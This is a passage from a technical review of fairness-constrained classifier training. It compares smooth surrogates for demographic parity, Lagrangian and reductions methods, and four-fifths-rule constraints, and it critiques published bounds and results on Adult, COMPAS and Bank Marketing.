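Padh and colleagues proposed tanh(c max(0, f)) in 2020. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1, and replacing negative scores with 0 removes its lower half. They proved that the resulting function approaches the step at every fixed score as c grows, but they chose c = 3 because a larger c makes the gradients behave worse.

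This function is flat below the threshold, whatever the value of c. The penalty therefore has zero gradient with respect to a rejected person's score, and cannot directly turn a rejection into an acceptance. It can only lower the scores of accepted people in the favoured group, or raise the scores of people in the other group who are already accepted, and the second adjustment changes no decisions. The penalty affects rejected people's scores only because they depend on the same parameters as everyone else's.

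In tests on four datasets, Padh and colleagues usually reached a lower error rate than earlier methods, and the methods with smaller disparities were often close to a constant classifier. But Padh and colleagues trained a neural network with an algorithm that looks for steps that reduce both objectives at once. They took the results for the other methods from Lohaus and colleagues, who had used linear and kernel classifiers, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of the hyperbolic tangent from those of the network and the algorithm.

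*Scalable and Stable Surrogates for Flexible Classifiers with Fairness Constraints* (Bendekgey and Sudderth, 2021) studied the sigmoid. The sigmoid of the log-odds is the predicted probability, so S is the difference between the groups' mean probabilities. In the earlier example of twenty people, the groups have equal mean scores, so S is zero although the disparity is 0.3.

The sigmoid can be much further off than that. An accepted person's sigmoid value lies between 1/2 and 1, and a rejected person's between 0 and 1/2. If a share p_A of group A is accepted, the group's mean lies between p_A/2 and (1 + p_A)/2. The same holds for group B, so S can be anywhere between (D − 1)/2 and (D + 1)/2. If everyone in group A scores 0.01 and everyone in group B scores −0.01, S is only 0.005, but the disparity D is 1.

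Bendekgey and Sudderth guarantee that D ≤ 2S + 1 for the sigmoid, because 2σ(f) is never below the step. To guarantee a disparity of at most 0.05, S would have to be −0.475 or lower, meaning group B's mean probability is at least 0.475 above group A's. The two researchers raised the penalty weight λ and watched the actual disparity, much as SearchFair does, rather than training to such a limit.

### Penalties that keep falling after the disparity has stopped

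The sigmoid's main advantage over the linear surrogate is that it is bounded. Bendekgey and Sudderth observed that an unbounded surrogate with a signed penalty can fall without limit even when the disparity does not fall enough, and they worked out when this happens.

Suppose that 5% of group A and 1% of group B have a certain job, that group A is favoured, and that the model has one weight for this job. Lowering the weight by 1 reduces the difference in mean scores by 0.04, so the penalty falls by 0.04λ. The cross-entropy rises by at most 1 for each person who has the job and label 1. If these people make up 0.4% of the data, the average cross-entropy rises by at most 0.004. For λ above 0.004/0.04 = 0.1, the objective therefore keeps falling as the weight goes to minus infinity. Once everyone with the job gets a negative decision, lowering the weight further changes no decisions and leaves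 the disparity the same.

On Adult, Bendekgey and Sudderth found that the indicator for protective-service jobs causes this at any λ above about 0.066. Accuracy barely changes, because only 4% of records have that job, but the cross-entropy becomes enormous. The sigmoid avoids the problem because its slope goes to zero at both ends.

A single outlier can also greatly increase the error rate of a classifier trained with the linear surrogate. In a synthetic example, a linear classifier trained this way had an error rate of 0.26 at a disparity of 0.03. Bendekgey and Sudderth then added one person to group B with label 1 and inputs of 1,000, far outside the range of the other data. The classifier trained without a penalty did not change, since it already classified this person correctly. With the linear surrogate, the error rate at the same disparity rose to 0.47.

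The log-sigmoid is bounded below but not above, and it has been used in two ways. The first expresses the disparity as the share of yes decisions in A plus the share of no decisions in B, minus 1, similarly to a 2019 conference paper by Wu, Zhang and Wu. It then replaces the step function in each share with a log-sigmoid divided by ln 2, which never lies below the step, so the surrogate is an upper bound on the disparity.

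The second way chooses the log-sigmoid's form by each person's true label, so that the penalty merges with the cross-entropy. The result is ordinary training in which each person's weight depends on their group and label. If group A makes up two thirds of the data and λ is 0.1, people in A get a weight of 1.15 if their label is 0 and 0.85 if it is 1. In group B, the corresponding weights are 0.7 and 1.3. For a linear model, the objective stays convex as long as no weight is negative. This version has weaker guarantees, but Bendekgey and Sudderth found it worked very well in practice.

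Bendekgey and Sudderth also trained deep networks, which can learn features that make the runaway easier. On CelebA photographs, the linear surrogate collapsed almost at once, with a cross-entropy about a thousand times that of the other methods. The sigmoid did not collapse, but its accuracy was slightly lower on the larger datasets, perhaps because of extra local optima. According to their *Supplement*, the main comparisons use a single split into training and test data and have no error bars. Small differences between the bounded methods therefore mean little, but the thousandfold difference in cross-entropy is too large to dismiss on those grounds.

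### Steeper sigmoids and vanishing gradients

Multiplying the sigmoid's input by a factor w > 1 brings it closer to the step function. Yao and colleagues proposed this form, σ(wf), in 2023 and called it the general sigmoid. In the example of twenty people, where the disparity is 0.3, S is 0 for w = 1, 0.17 for w = 4 and 0.299 for w = 16.

The right multiplier depends on the scale of the scores. Jain, Huber and Elmasri (2021), in *Increasing Fairness in Predictions Using Bias Parity Score Based Loss Function Regularization*, saw that their fairness loss changed when a score rose from 0.6 to 0.7, although the decision was yes in both cases. To reduce this effect, they subtracted 0.5 from the score and applied a sigmoid with no multiplier. But their scores were probabilities, so the sigmoid received numbers between −0.5 and 0.5. Over that interval it is almost a straight line from 0.38 to 0.62,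 and a rise in the score from 0.6 to 0.7 still covers about a tenth of the range, as it did without the sigmoid. Khatti and colleagues also started from outputs between 0 and 1, but used a multiplier of 50, which makes the sigmoid run from almost 0 to almost 1.

The cost of a large w is that the penalty has almost no slope away from the threshold. The slope of σ(wf) is

wσ(wf)(1 − σ(wf)),

which equals w/4 at the threshold and shrinks roughly in proportion to e^(−w|f|) further out.

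| w | Slope at f = 0 | Slope at f = 0.5 | Slope at f = 1 | Slope at f = 2 | Scores where φ is between 0.1 and 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.10 | −2.20 to 2.20 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.001 | −0.55 to 0.55 |
| 16 | 4.00 | 0.005 | 0.000002 | about 10⁻¹³ | −0.14 to 0.14 |

With w = 16, a person with a score of −1 has a predicted probability of 0.27 and might well be a candidate for a yes, but the penalty's gradient at that score is almost zero. Nearly all of the penalty's gradient comes from the few people close to the threshold. Suppose that women are a third of the data and that 5% of them score between −0.14 and 0.14. A random batch of 32 people then has a 58% chance of including none of the women in that range.

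It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Yao and colleagues warn that a very large w makes training harder, and Bendekgey and Sudderth expected vanishing gradients to be a problem for the sigmoid in deep networks even without a multiplier. But Khatti and colleagues did not find that steeper curves made training harder when they used their own algorithm for constrained problems.

A large w does not rule out the failure with scores near zero either. If group A scores 0.01 and group B scores −0.01, S is only 0.08 with w = 16. The cross-entropy discourages such scores when the inputs predict the labels well, because scores near zero then fit the labels poorly.

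### Scores far from the threshold

Yao and colleagues explain the advantage of bounded surrogates by people who score far from the threshold. In symbols, their formula for the approximation gap is

D − S = (1/n_A) Σ_A [1(f_i > 0) − φ(f_i)] − (1/n_B) Σ_B [1(f_i > 0) − φ(f_i)],

where 1(f_i > 0) is 1 for a yes and 0 for a no, and each sum runs over one group. With the linear surrogate, a person with a score of 5 contributes 1 − 5 = −4. With the sigmoid, the same person contributes 0.007, and nobody contributes more than 0.5 in either direction.

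To see how common such people are, Yao and colleagues trained logistic regression on 70% of each dataset, with and without a covariance constraint, and drew box plots of the scores for the other 30%. They counted points outside the boxes' range as far from the threshold. These points made up 7.61% of the test data on Adult, 5.12% on COMPAS and 0.82% on Bank Marketing, and almost all of them received positive decisions.

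Shares of this size can matter. If 7.6% of group A had a score of 5 and nobody in group B did, these people would shift the linear surrogate's gap by −0.30 and the sigmoid's by 0.0005. If both groups had the same share of such people, at equal distances, the effects would cancel. The percentages do not show how the far points divide between the groups, so they do not measure the gap.

### Results on Adult, Bank Marketing and COMPAS

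Yao and colleagues then compared the surrogates on the same three datasets.

- Adult has 48,842 census records with 14 attributes. The label is again an income above $50,000, and the groups are 32,650 men and 16,192 women.
- Bank Marketing has 41,188 clients of a bank and 20 inputs. The task is to predict whether a client will take out a term deposit. The groups are the 39,210 clients in one age range, 25 to 60, and the 1,978 outside it.
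- COMPAS takes its name from a risk score that US courts use. The task is to predict whether a defendant will reoffend within two years, so a positive decision is bad for the person. The groups are African-American and Caucasian defendants, 3,175 in the larger group and 2,103 in the smaller.

They trained linear classifiers on a random 70% of each dataset, used 5% for validation and tested on the remaining 25%. For the steep sigmoid they tried penalty weights from 0.1 to 5 and chose w from 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 according to fairness on the validation data. The table gives test results, with the standard deviation of the absolute disparity after the ± sign. "Hinge" is max(f + 1, 0).

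| Surrogate | Adult: error | Adult: disparity | Bank: error | Bank: disparity | COMPAS: error | COMPAS: disparity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.162 | 0.182 ± 0.018 | 0.090 | 0.192 ± 0.003 | 0.334 | 0.281 ± 0.035 |
| Linear | 0.190 | 0.060 ± 0.020 | 0.108 | 0.037 ± 0.041 | 0.364 | 0.039 ± 0.022 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.192 | 0.052 ± 0.025 | 0.106 | 0.043 ± 0.038 | 0.371 | 0.039 ± 0.021 |
| Hinge | 0.192 | 0.051 ± 0.025 | 0.109 | 0.035 ± 0.037 | 0.375 | 0.033 ± 0.021 |
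| Sigmoid | 0.198 | 0.033 ± 0.011 | 0.111 | 0.021 ± 0.044 | 0.371 | 0.034 ± 0.013 |
| Steep sigmoid | 0.195 | 0.029 ± 0.010 | 0.111 | 0.014 ± 0.031 | 0.373 | 0.030 ± 0.018 |

Every surrogate removed most of the disparity. They differed most clearly on Adult, where the two sigmoids left about half as much disparity as the linear surrogate, at a slightly higher error rate. The steep sigmoid had the smallest average disparity on all three datasets, but it beat the plain sigmoid by only 0.004 to 0.007, well below one standard deviation in each case. It was also tuned over five values of w, and since w = 1 is the plain sigmoid, the other four gave it extra chances to do better. The COMPAS validation set had only about 264 people, so the disparity used to choose w could have a standard deviation of up to 0.06, by the variance bound of Yao and colleagues.

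The Bank results look best but are the least informative, because only about 11% of the clients took out a deposit. A classifier that always predicts no therefore has an error rate of about 0.11 and a disparity of zero, and the two sigmoid classifiers are hardly more accurate than that. Bank also had the fewest far points, yet the steep sigmoid's relative improvement over the linear surrogate was largest there. Far points may well be part of the explanation, but their frequency did not predict the benefit on these three datasets.

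### How large the disparity can still be

A guarantee is possible if nobody's surrogate value is near the middle. Suppose that all values lie between 0 and 1, that everyone with a yes has a value of at least 1 − γ, and that everyone with a no has a value of at most γ, for some γ below 1/2. Write p_A for the share of group A with a yes and m_A for the group's mean surrogate value. The people with a yes add between p_A(1 − γ) and p_A to this mean, and the people with a no add between 0 and (1 − p_A)γ. Therefore

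p_A(1 − γ) ≤ m_A ≤ p_A(1 − γ) + γ.

The same limits hold for group B. Subtracting B's upper limit from A's lower limit gives

S ≥ (1 − γ)D − γ, and so D ≤ (S + γ)/(1 − γ).

Exchanging the groups gives the same limit for −D. If the absolute value of S is at most ε, then

|D| ≤ (ε + γ)/(1 − γ).

This limit cannot be improved without more information, because D reaches it if group A's values are 1 − γ for a yes and 0 for a no, while group B's are 1 for a yes and γ for a no.

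Yao and colleagues give a smaller bound, ε/2 + γ, and so do Khatti and colleagues, with ε + γ. A simple case contradicts both. Suppose everyone in group A gets a yes with a surrogate value of 0.9, and everyone in group B gets a no with a value of 0.1. Then γ is 0.1, S is 0.8 and the disparity is 1. The bound derived above gives 0.9/0.9 = 1, which equals the disparity. The formula of Yao and colleagues gives 0.8/2 + 0.1 = 0.5, and that of Khatti and colleagues gives 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9.

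The proof by Yao and colleagues assumes that the surrogate passes through the origin and that its value at −f is minus its value at f. This is true of tanh(f), which runs from −1 to 1, but not of the sigmoid, for which σ(−f) = 1 − σ(f). On a scale from −1 to 1, a yes and a no are 2 apart instead of 1, which is why the formula divides ε by 2. Their formula is correct on that scale. Doubling the values in the example and subtracting 1 gives 0.8 and −0.8, so S becomes 1.6, γ becomes 0.2, and the formula gives 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.

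Khatti and colleagues adapted the proof to surrogates between 0 and 1 by applying the same rescaling. But the rescaling doubles the distance to the extremes, so a value within γ of 1 ends up only within 2γ of 1. Their proof uses γ instead of 2γ at this step. With 2γ, the remaining steps give a bound of ε + 2γ, which is valid but looser than (ε + γ)/(1 − γ) whenever ε + 2γ is below 1.

The correction to Khatti and colleagues' formula is tiny when γ is small. With ε = 0.02 and γ = 0.01, their formula gives 0.030, and the correct bound is 0.0303. Yao and colleagues' formula gives 0.020, which is a third too low. The general conclusion of both papers still holds, because the disparity is small if ε and γ are both small.

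Making γ small is harder. For γ = 0.01, everyone's score must be at least 4.6/w away from the threshold. With w = 1, this excludes all predicted probabilities between 0.01 and 0.99, which is unrealistic for most data. With w = 16, it excludes only those between 0.43 and 0.57, but some people's predictions will usually fall in that range too.

Yao and colleagues therefore have a second theorem that allows exceptions. In the derivation above, an exception's sigmoid value can be as far off as 1/2 instead of γ. If shares q_A and q_B of the two groups are exceptions, the bound becomes

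|D| ≤ [ε + γ + (1/2 − γ)(q_A + q_B)]/(1 − γ).

With ε = 0.02, γ = 0.01 and 10% exceptions in each group, the bound is 0.13. A small penalty therefore falls well short of guaranteeing a disparity of at most 0.05, even with a steep sigmoid. The bound assumes the worst case, where the errors in the two groups go in opposite directions. In practice they partly cancel, which is probably why the plain sigmoid did almost as well as the steep one on Adult, even though it has no useful guarantee.

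Yao and colleagues also use their second theorem to argue for training on groups of equal size, because a fixed number of exceptions affects the bound least when neither group is small. If the same share of each group is near the threshold, however, the bound does not depend on group size. They did find smaller disparities after copying records from the smaller group or dropping records from the larger one, though the error rate sometimes rose. Resampling also changes the trained classifier, so this experiment does not test the theorem.

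### Rescaling one group's surrogate

The approximation gap can also be removed directly, for one classifier at a time. Yao and colleagues multiply group B's surrogate by a factor κ, so that the surrogate disparity becomes m_A − κm_B. Setting this equal to the measured disparity D gives

κ = (m_A − D)/m_B.

For the twenty people with equal mean scores, κ = (0.5 − 0.3)/0.5 = 0.4. The rescaled surrogate is 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.3, which equals the disparity.

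This holds only until the classifier changes. The method, called the balanced surrogate, therefore alternates between training and updating κ. It starts from a classifier trained without a penalty. In each round, it trains with the current κ, computes a new value, and moves κ nine tenths of the way towards it. It stops when κ changes by 0.01 or less. If κ becomes zero or negative, the method stops updating κ and resets it to 1.

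Rescaling also makes the linear surrogate depend on the overall level of the scores. Adding a constant to everyone's score doesn't change the surrogate when κ = 1, but when κ = 0.4, lowering everyone's score by 1 lowers the surrogate by 0.6. A signed penalty then also favours giving fewer people a yes.

The next table shows the average absolute disparity on test data without and with balancing.

| Surrogate | Adult | Bank | COMPAS |
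|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.060 → 0.053 | 0.037 → 0.032 | 0.039 → 0.035 |
| Log-sigmoid | 0.052 → 0.041 | 0.043 → 0.040 | 0.039 → 0.036 |
| Hinge | 0.051 → 0.042 | 0.035 → 0.029 | 0.033 → 0.033 |
| Sigmoid | 0.033 → 0.037 | 0.021 → 0.024 | 0.034 → 0.031 |
| Steep sigmoid | 0.029 → 0.037 | 0.014 → 0.013 | 0.030 → 0.029 |

Balancing helped the three unbounded surrogates in eight of nine cases and made no difference in the ninth. It helped the two sigmoids in three cases and hurt them in three. Yao and colleagues explain that an unbounded surrogate can be far from the disparity on the training data, so correcting it helps, whereas a sigmoid is already close. What remains for the sigmoid is mostly the sampling gap, which κ cannot correct because κ is computed from the training data alone. Forcing the training disparity even closer to zero may then fit chance features of the sample.

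The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. All the changes in the table are smaller than one standard deviation. Overfitting would lower the disparity on training data while raising it on test data, but Yao and colleagues report it only on test data.

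## Enforcing a limit on the disparity during training

A bank that uses a penalty to keep the disparity at or below 0.05 has to train with several penalty weights λ, measure each model's disparity and keep one model, because the right weight isn't known in advance, even with a very accurate surrogate. A fairness constraint instead sets the 0.05 limit directly. Training then means finding the model with the lowest cross-entropy among those within the limit, which is difficult because the disparity is still a step function of the scores.

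### A weight compared with a limit

Cotter, Jiang and colleagues (2018), in *Optimization with Non-Differentiable Constraints*, argue for limits because their meaning is absolute. A maximum disparity of 0.05 between men and women means the same thing if the bank later adds a limit for age groups. But a penalty weight tuned for sex alone may give a different disparity once the bank adds a second penalty to the objective.

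Even a single penalty weight can be hard to set. Kliachkin, Lepšová and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network on census data with a penalty on the difference in accuracy between two groups. They wanted the groups' average losses to differ by at most 0.005. The table shows validation results for five penalty weights, averaged over five runs.

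| Penalty weight | Cross-entropy | Violation of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.406 | 0.020 |
| 1 | 0.406 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 0.421 | 0.012 |
| 3 | 0.539 | 0.004 |
| 4 | 0.676 | 0.001 |

Raising the weight from 1 to 2 achieved nothing, while raising it from 2 to 3 removed two thirds of the violation but made the cross-entropy much worse. At a weight of 4, the cross-entropy is close to 0.693, which is what a model gets by giving everyone a score of 0.5. Khatti and colleagues similarly found that a larger weight did not always reduce unfairness on law school records. They think this happens because the training problem becomes harder to solve as the weight grows.

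Some limits have no matching weight at all. Suppose that training can produce only three models.

| Model | Error rate | Disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 0.15 | 0.20 |
| Compromise | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Parity | 0.20 | 0.00 |

With a disparity limit of 0.10, the compromise model is the best single choice, but no value of λ makes it the model with the lowest error + λ × disparity. The accurate model has a lower total than the compromise model whenever λ is below 0.33, and the parity model has a lower total than the compromise model whenever λ is above 0.125. As λ rises past 0.25, the minimum therefore switches directly from the accurate model to the parity model. If the error and the disparity were both convex functions of the model's parameters, some λ would give the same solution as the limit, under mild conditions, but the disparity is not convex even for a linear classifier.

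### Adjusting the weight during training

A common way to impose a limit is to adjust the weight λ during training, raising it when the disparity is above the limit and lowering it when the disparity is below. Used this way, λ is called a Lagrange multiplier.

Suppose the limit is 0.10 for the same three models, and λ starts at 0. Each round of training finds the model with the lowest total for the current λ, then changes λ by 0.4 times the excess of that model's disparity over the limit. The accurate model is 0.10 above the limit, so λ rises by 0.04 per round and reaches 0.28 in round 8. At that value, the parity model has the lowest total. It is 0.10 below the limit, so λ falls back to 0.24 and the accurate model returns. The two models then alternate forever, so the final model depends on the round in which training stops.

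Averaged over all the rounds, the disparity comes close to the limit. Over 100 rounds, training produces the accurate model 53 times and the parity model 47 times. A bank that drew one of these 100 results at random for each applicant would have an expected disparity of 0.106. With more rounds, the expected disparity approaches 0.10 and the expected error rate approaches 0.175, which is lower than the compromise model's 0.19. This happens because λ adds up the excesses from all the rounds, so as long as λ stays bounded, the average excess must shrink in inverse proportion to the number of rounds.

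The example assumes that training can minimise the error and the disparity directly, which gradient descent cannot do. Replacing the disparity with a surrogate throughout would enforce the limit on the surrogate instead. Cotter and colleagues therefore use the surrogate only to update the model, which requires the slope of the disparity. They update λ using the true rates, because that step requires only the disparity's value, which a computer can get by counting decisions.

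A limit on the absolute disparity counts as two constraints, one in each direction. With m constraints there are m + 1 weights, one for each constraint and one for the cross-entropy, and they always sum to 1.

1. Start with equal weights.
2. Form the weighted sum of the cross-entropy and the surrogates for the constraints, and move the model's parameters a small step against its gradient.
3. Count the model's actual decisions to find how far it is above or below each limit.
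4. Increase the weight of any constraint that the model violates. Since the weights sum to 1, this reduces the weight of the cross-entropy.
5. Save the model and go back to step 2.
6. At the end, keep all the saved models. For each new decision, draw one of them at random, with probability proportional to the weight that the cross-entropy had in its round.

The last step favours models from rounds in which the limits were satisfied, because the cross-entropy had more weight then.

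The model's parameters and the weights are the moves of two players in a game. The surrogate appears in only one player's objective, so the game is not zero-sum, meaning that one player's gain need not equal the other's loss. For such a game, no efficient method is known for finding a Nash equilibrium, in which neither player gains by changing strategy alone. Cotter and colleagues settle for a weaker condition, which they call a semi-coarse correlated equilibrium. It requires that no single fixed model would have done noticeably better against the sequence of weights, and that no fixed rule for moving weight from one term to another, applied in every round, would have noticeably increased the weighted violation.

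This weaker equilibrium is enough to limit how far real decisions violate the constraints. If ε is the most that the weights could still gain from such a rule, and w is the average weight of the cross-entropy, then the expected violation of each true constraint is at most ε/w. For example, if ε is 0.002 and w is 0.4, the disparity of the mixture exceeds the limit by at most 0.005 on the training data. The proof for neural networks assumes an optimiser that gets close to the global minimum in every round. In practice, Cotter and colleagues used gradient descent, which is not guaranteed to do this.

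The theorem gives a weaker guarantee about accuracy, which is that the mixture's cross-entropy is nearly as low as that of the best model satisfying the surrogate constraints. The theorem requires surrogates that never lie below the step. If these are convex, no model can satisfy a tight limit in both directions, which was also the problem with the bounds of Zhang and colleagues. The theorem then gives no guarantee about accuracy and no lower bound on w. A steep sigmoid, shifted and scaled so that it stays above the step, avoids this problem because it is not convex.

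### Mixtures of models and single models

A randomised classifier that mixes hundreds of saved models is awkward to use because every model must be kept in storage to make predictions. *FIFA* (2022) gives this as the reason why practitioners with large networks prefer a single model. Cotter and colleagues reduce the number of models by computing each one's loss and true violations, then solving a linear programme for the best probabilities. The solution never needs more than m + 1 models for m limits. For the three models above, with one limit, the solution uses the accurate model and the parity model with probability one half each.

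A mixture can also give different decisions to two applicants with identical records, which gives a rejected applicant a reason to apply again. The bank cannot solve this by drawing one model at random and using it for everybody, because its disparity would then be either 0.20 or 0, rather than their average of 0.10.

Cotter and colleagues tested demographic parity with a linear classifier on Bank Marketing, which they split into five age groups of equal size. They allowed each group's rate of positive decisions to exceed the overall rate by at most 0.02. The rates of two groups can still differ by more than 0.02. If 10% of all clients get a positive decision, four groups could be at 12% and the fifth at 2%. The table shows the largest excess in any group.

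| Rates used to update the weights | Final classifier | Test error | Largest excess, training | Largest excess, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | Single model | 0.094 | 0.040 | 0.035 |
| Surrogate | Last model | 0.114 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Surrogate | Mixture | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.017 |
| True rates | Last model | 0.095 | 0.019 | 0.017 |
| True rates | Mixture | 0.095 | 0.020 | 0.022 |
| True rates | Best single model | 0.093 | 0.020 | 0.016 |

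With the surrogate in both updates, the last model predicted the negative class for everyone, as expected when the surrogate constraints are impossible to satisfy. With true rates, the last model was a usable classifier. But the mixture made from the surrogate runs did about as well, because the linear programme that selected it uses true rates and can correct much of the problem after training. The remaining differences in error are too small to interpret, since 0.002 on this test set is about 18 people.

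The choice mattered more for a small neural network on COMPAS, where Cotter and colleagues limited how far any group's true positive rate could exceed the overall one. The unconstrained network exceeded the limit by 0.115 on the training data. With the surrogate in both updates, the last model did worse, exceeding it by 0.128. The mixture trained with true rates exceeded it by less than 0.001 on the training data and by 0.011 on the test data. Its test error was 0.317, compared with 0.311 for the unconstrained network.

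A single well-chosen model often did as well as a mixture. To choose one, Cotter and colleagues ranked all the saved models by loss and again by largest violation, then took the model whose worse rank of the two was best. They also tried a simpler rule for updating the weights, which has no theoretical guarantee, and it worked about as well. The theory requires random mixtures because it must cover cases like the three models above. Real training passes through many intermediate models, and one of them may be both accurate and within the limit.

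### Reducing the problem to weighted errors

*A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification* (Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues, 2018) presented a closely related method earlier the same year. It also adjusts the constraint weights using true rates and returns a random mixture. But it treats the training of each model as a black box, so it works with decision trees or any other classifier that accepts a weight for each person.

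This is possible because the error rate and the disparity are both sums over individual decisions. Suppose there are 600 people in group A and 400 in group B, λ = 0.2, and each error adds 1 to the total penalty. A yes for someone in group A then adds an extra 0.2 × 1000/600 = 0.33, and a yes for someone in group B subtracts 0.2 × 1000/400 = 0.5. The best decisions minimise the total penalty, which is the same as minimising weighted errors.

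| Group | True label | Cost of yes | Cost of no | Weight of the person in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| A | 0 | 1.33 | 0 | 1.33 |
| B | 1 | −0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| B | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

For λ above 0.4, a yes is penalized less than a no even for people in group B with label 0, so the method trains on them as if their label were 1. Each round trains a new classifier with the current weights and then adjusts λ according to the true violations of the limit. Training stops when neither a different classifier nor a different λ could improve its side of the objective by more than a small tolerance. The finished classifier does not need anyone's group as an input.

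The game here is zero-sum, which simplifies the theory, but only because Agarwal and colleagues assume a learner that minimises weighted errors exactly. Most learners minimise a weighted surrogate such as cross-entropy, so in practice both methods train the model on a surrogate and set the weights from counts.

This method limits the difference between each group's rate and the overall rate, so two groups on opposite sides of the overall rate can differ by up to twice the limit. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) warns about this in the version packaged in the toolkit AIF360. Someone who wants a disparity of at most 0.05 between groups should enter 0.025. The packaged version also avoids random mixtures by training one classifier for each λ on a grid and keeping the best, so again there may be no λ that matches the limit.

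*A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026) extends the approach to tasks with more than two classes. In *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) put the constraint on the training weights. They start from AdaBoost, which combines many simple rules and trains each one with extra weight on the people whom the earlier rules got wrong. Before each round, they change these weights as little as possible so that, for example, the people with label 1 have nearly the same total weight in each group. The change makes the next rule less accurate by an amount they can bound.

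The constraint holds exactly in every round, but it applies to the training data, not to any decision. Asiaee and Aryan say that it does not guarantee a fair classifier. In their experiments, the version for demographic parity could reduce the disparity on the Adult and German Credit datasets, though the strongest reductions needed very tight settings. Agarwal and colleagues' method reached lower disparities but lost more accuracy.

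### The four-fifths rule as a hard limit

Khatti and colleagues wanted a single model, rather than a mixture, that keeps to a stated limit. They used the 80% rule, or four-fifths rule, which Zafar and colleagues had also aimed for. It comes from US federal guidelines on employee selection, which compare each group's selection rate with the highest rate among the groups.

The rule limits a ratio, so it can give a different result from a limit on the disparity. Rates of 50% and 40% just pass, with a disparity of 0.10. Rates of 5% and 3% fail, although the disparity is only 0.02. The ratio also depends on which decision counts as positive. In the law school data, 92.3% of one racial group and 72.3% of the other have a positive label, a ratio of 0.78. For negative labels the shares are 7.7% and 27.7%, a ratio of 0.28, while the disparity is 0.20 in both cases. Cotter and colleagues warn that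 training can also satisfy a limit on the ratio in an unintended way, by changing the overall rate. Raising rates of 30% and 10% to 70% and 50% improves the ratio from 0.33 to 0.71 but leaves the disparity at 0.20.

In training, Khatti and colleagues replace each group's rate with the mean of a smooth function φ. With δ = 0.8, the constraints are

0.8 × (mean φ in A) ≤ mean φ in B, and 0.8 × (mean φ in B) ≤ mean φ in A.

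They compared two choices of φ, the sigmoid and a new function they call the smoothed step. The smoothed step is built from a ramp that is 0 for inputs below −0.5, rises in a straight line, and is 1 for inputs above 0.5. Each of the ramp's two corners comes from a term of the form max(t, 0). Replacing max(t, 0) with ½(t + √(t² + μ)), for a small positive μ, rounds the corners.

Their optimiser handles the constraints directly. At each step it approximates the objective by a quadratic function and the constraints by linear ones, then solves that simpler problem to find the next change in the parameters. They used it to train the same two models as in their covariance experiments: the Adult network (26,048 training records, grouped by sex) and the linear model of the law school records (16,638, grouped by race).

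For a range of values of δ, they compared the requested ratio with the ratio of actual positive decisions. Without scaling, the smoothed step nearly achieved the requested ratio, but the sigmoid fell far short of it. After they multiplied the input of φ by 50, both functions closely matched the requested ratio.

The unscaled sigmoid had the same problem as that of Jain and colleagues. With a threshold of 0.5, its input lies between −0.5 and 0.5, and its value between 0.38 and 0.62. The ratio of two group means therefore cannot fall below 0.61, so requesting any ratio up to that value has no effect. Even a request for 0.8 does little. If the model's output on Adult were 0.31 for every man and 0.11 for every woman, matching each group's share of positive labels, the sigmoid's means would be 0.45 and 0.40. Their ratio of 0.89 would already satisfy the constraint. The unscaled ramp returns the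 model's output, so its ratio would be 0.35, which violates the constraint. With scaling, the sigmoid's means are close to the actual rates of positive predictions unless many people score near the threshold.

The next table lists the error rates on the training data. Khatti and colleagues also imposed a second limit, which they call equal impact, both alone and together with the first.

| Limits | Error, law school | Error, Adult |
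|---|---|---|
| Ratio of at least 0.8 | 0.099 | 0.186 |
| Ratio of at least 0.9 | 0.101 | 0.192 |
| Equal impact only (0.8) | 0.101 | 0.154 |
| Ratio and equal impact (0.8) | 0.099 | 0.243 |
| Same decision for all | 0.109 | 0.244 |

On Adult, enforcing the four-fifths rule added at least three errors per hundred people, judging by the network with only the equal impact limit. Tightening the ratio from 0.8 to 0.9 added few more. The network with both limits is no more useful on Adult than predicting no for everyone. Khatti and colleagues present it as a success because it satisfied both limits, but the limits hold automatically if both groups' rates are zero. The law school results are little help in estimating the loss of accuracy, since the labels themselves have a ratio of 0.78 and the limit of 0.8 hardly changes anything.

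Khatti and colleagues report similar results on test data, but training is slow. One run on Adult with the smoothed step took more than six hours on a laptop, compared with two and a half for the covariance constraint. Khatti and colleagues argue that this still takes less time than tuning a penalty, which requires many runs. Training can use smaller batches if every batch has the same fixed number of people from each group, because the gradient of the difference in means is then correct on average.

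Stronger guarantees exist for quantities that are easier to constrain. *Differentiable Optimization Layers for Guaranteed Fairness in Deep Learning* builds limits on groups' expected values into the network itself, so they hold both in training and when the network makes predictions. It leaves aside demographic parity of yes-or-no decisions because that problem is nonconvex.

A limit on a surrogate can also be useful when the surrogate does not precisely match the actual disparity. In *Robustness Within a Fairness Budget*, Rivas and Frank (2026) combined such a limit with adversarial training, which prepares a classifier for deliberately altered inputs. They limited the square of a smooth version of the disparity and then measured the disparity of the actual decisions. A limit of 0.015 roughly halved the measured disparity compared with adversarial training alone. Tightening the limit consistently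 lowered both the disparity and the accuracy. It also put the group that had had the lower true positive rate ahead on that measure. Users of such a method can rely on a tighter limit to reduce the disparity, but they still have to measure by how much.

### Limits on the difference in loss

Many methods for constrained training avoid the step function by limiting the difference between the groups' average losses. Cross-entropy is already smooth, so these methods need no surrogate for the decisions. *Constraint-Aware Influence Estimation in Deep Constrained Learning* (2026), for example, trains an image network on 108,501 photographs of faces with such limits across seven racial groups.

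Equal losses do not imply equal rates of positive decisions. Suppose that six of ten people in group A and three of ten in group B have label 1, and that a model gives everyone with label 1 a score of 0.8 and everyone else a score of 0.2. Each person's cross-entropy is −ln 0.8 ≈ 0.22, so the groups' losses are identical, but their rates of positive decisions are 0.6 and 0.3, a disparity of 0.3.

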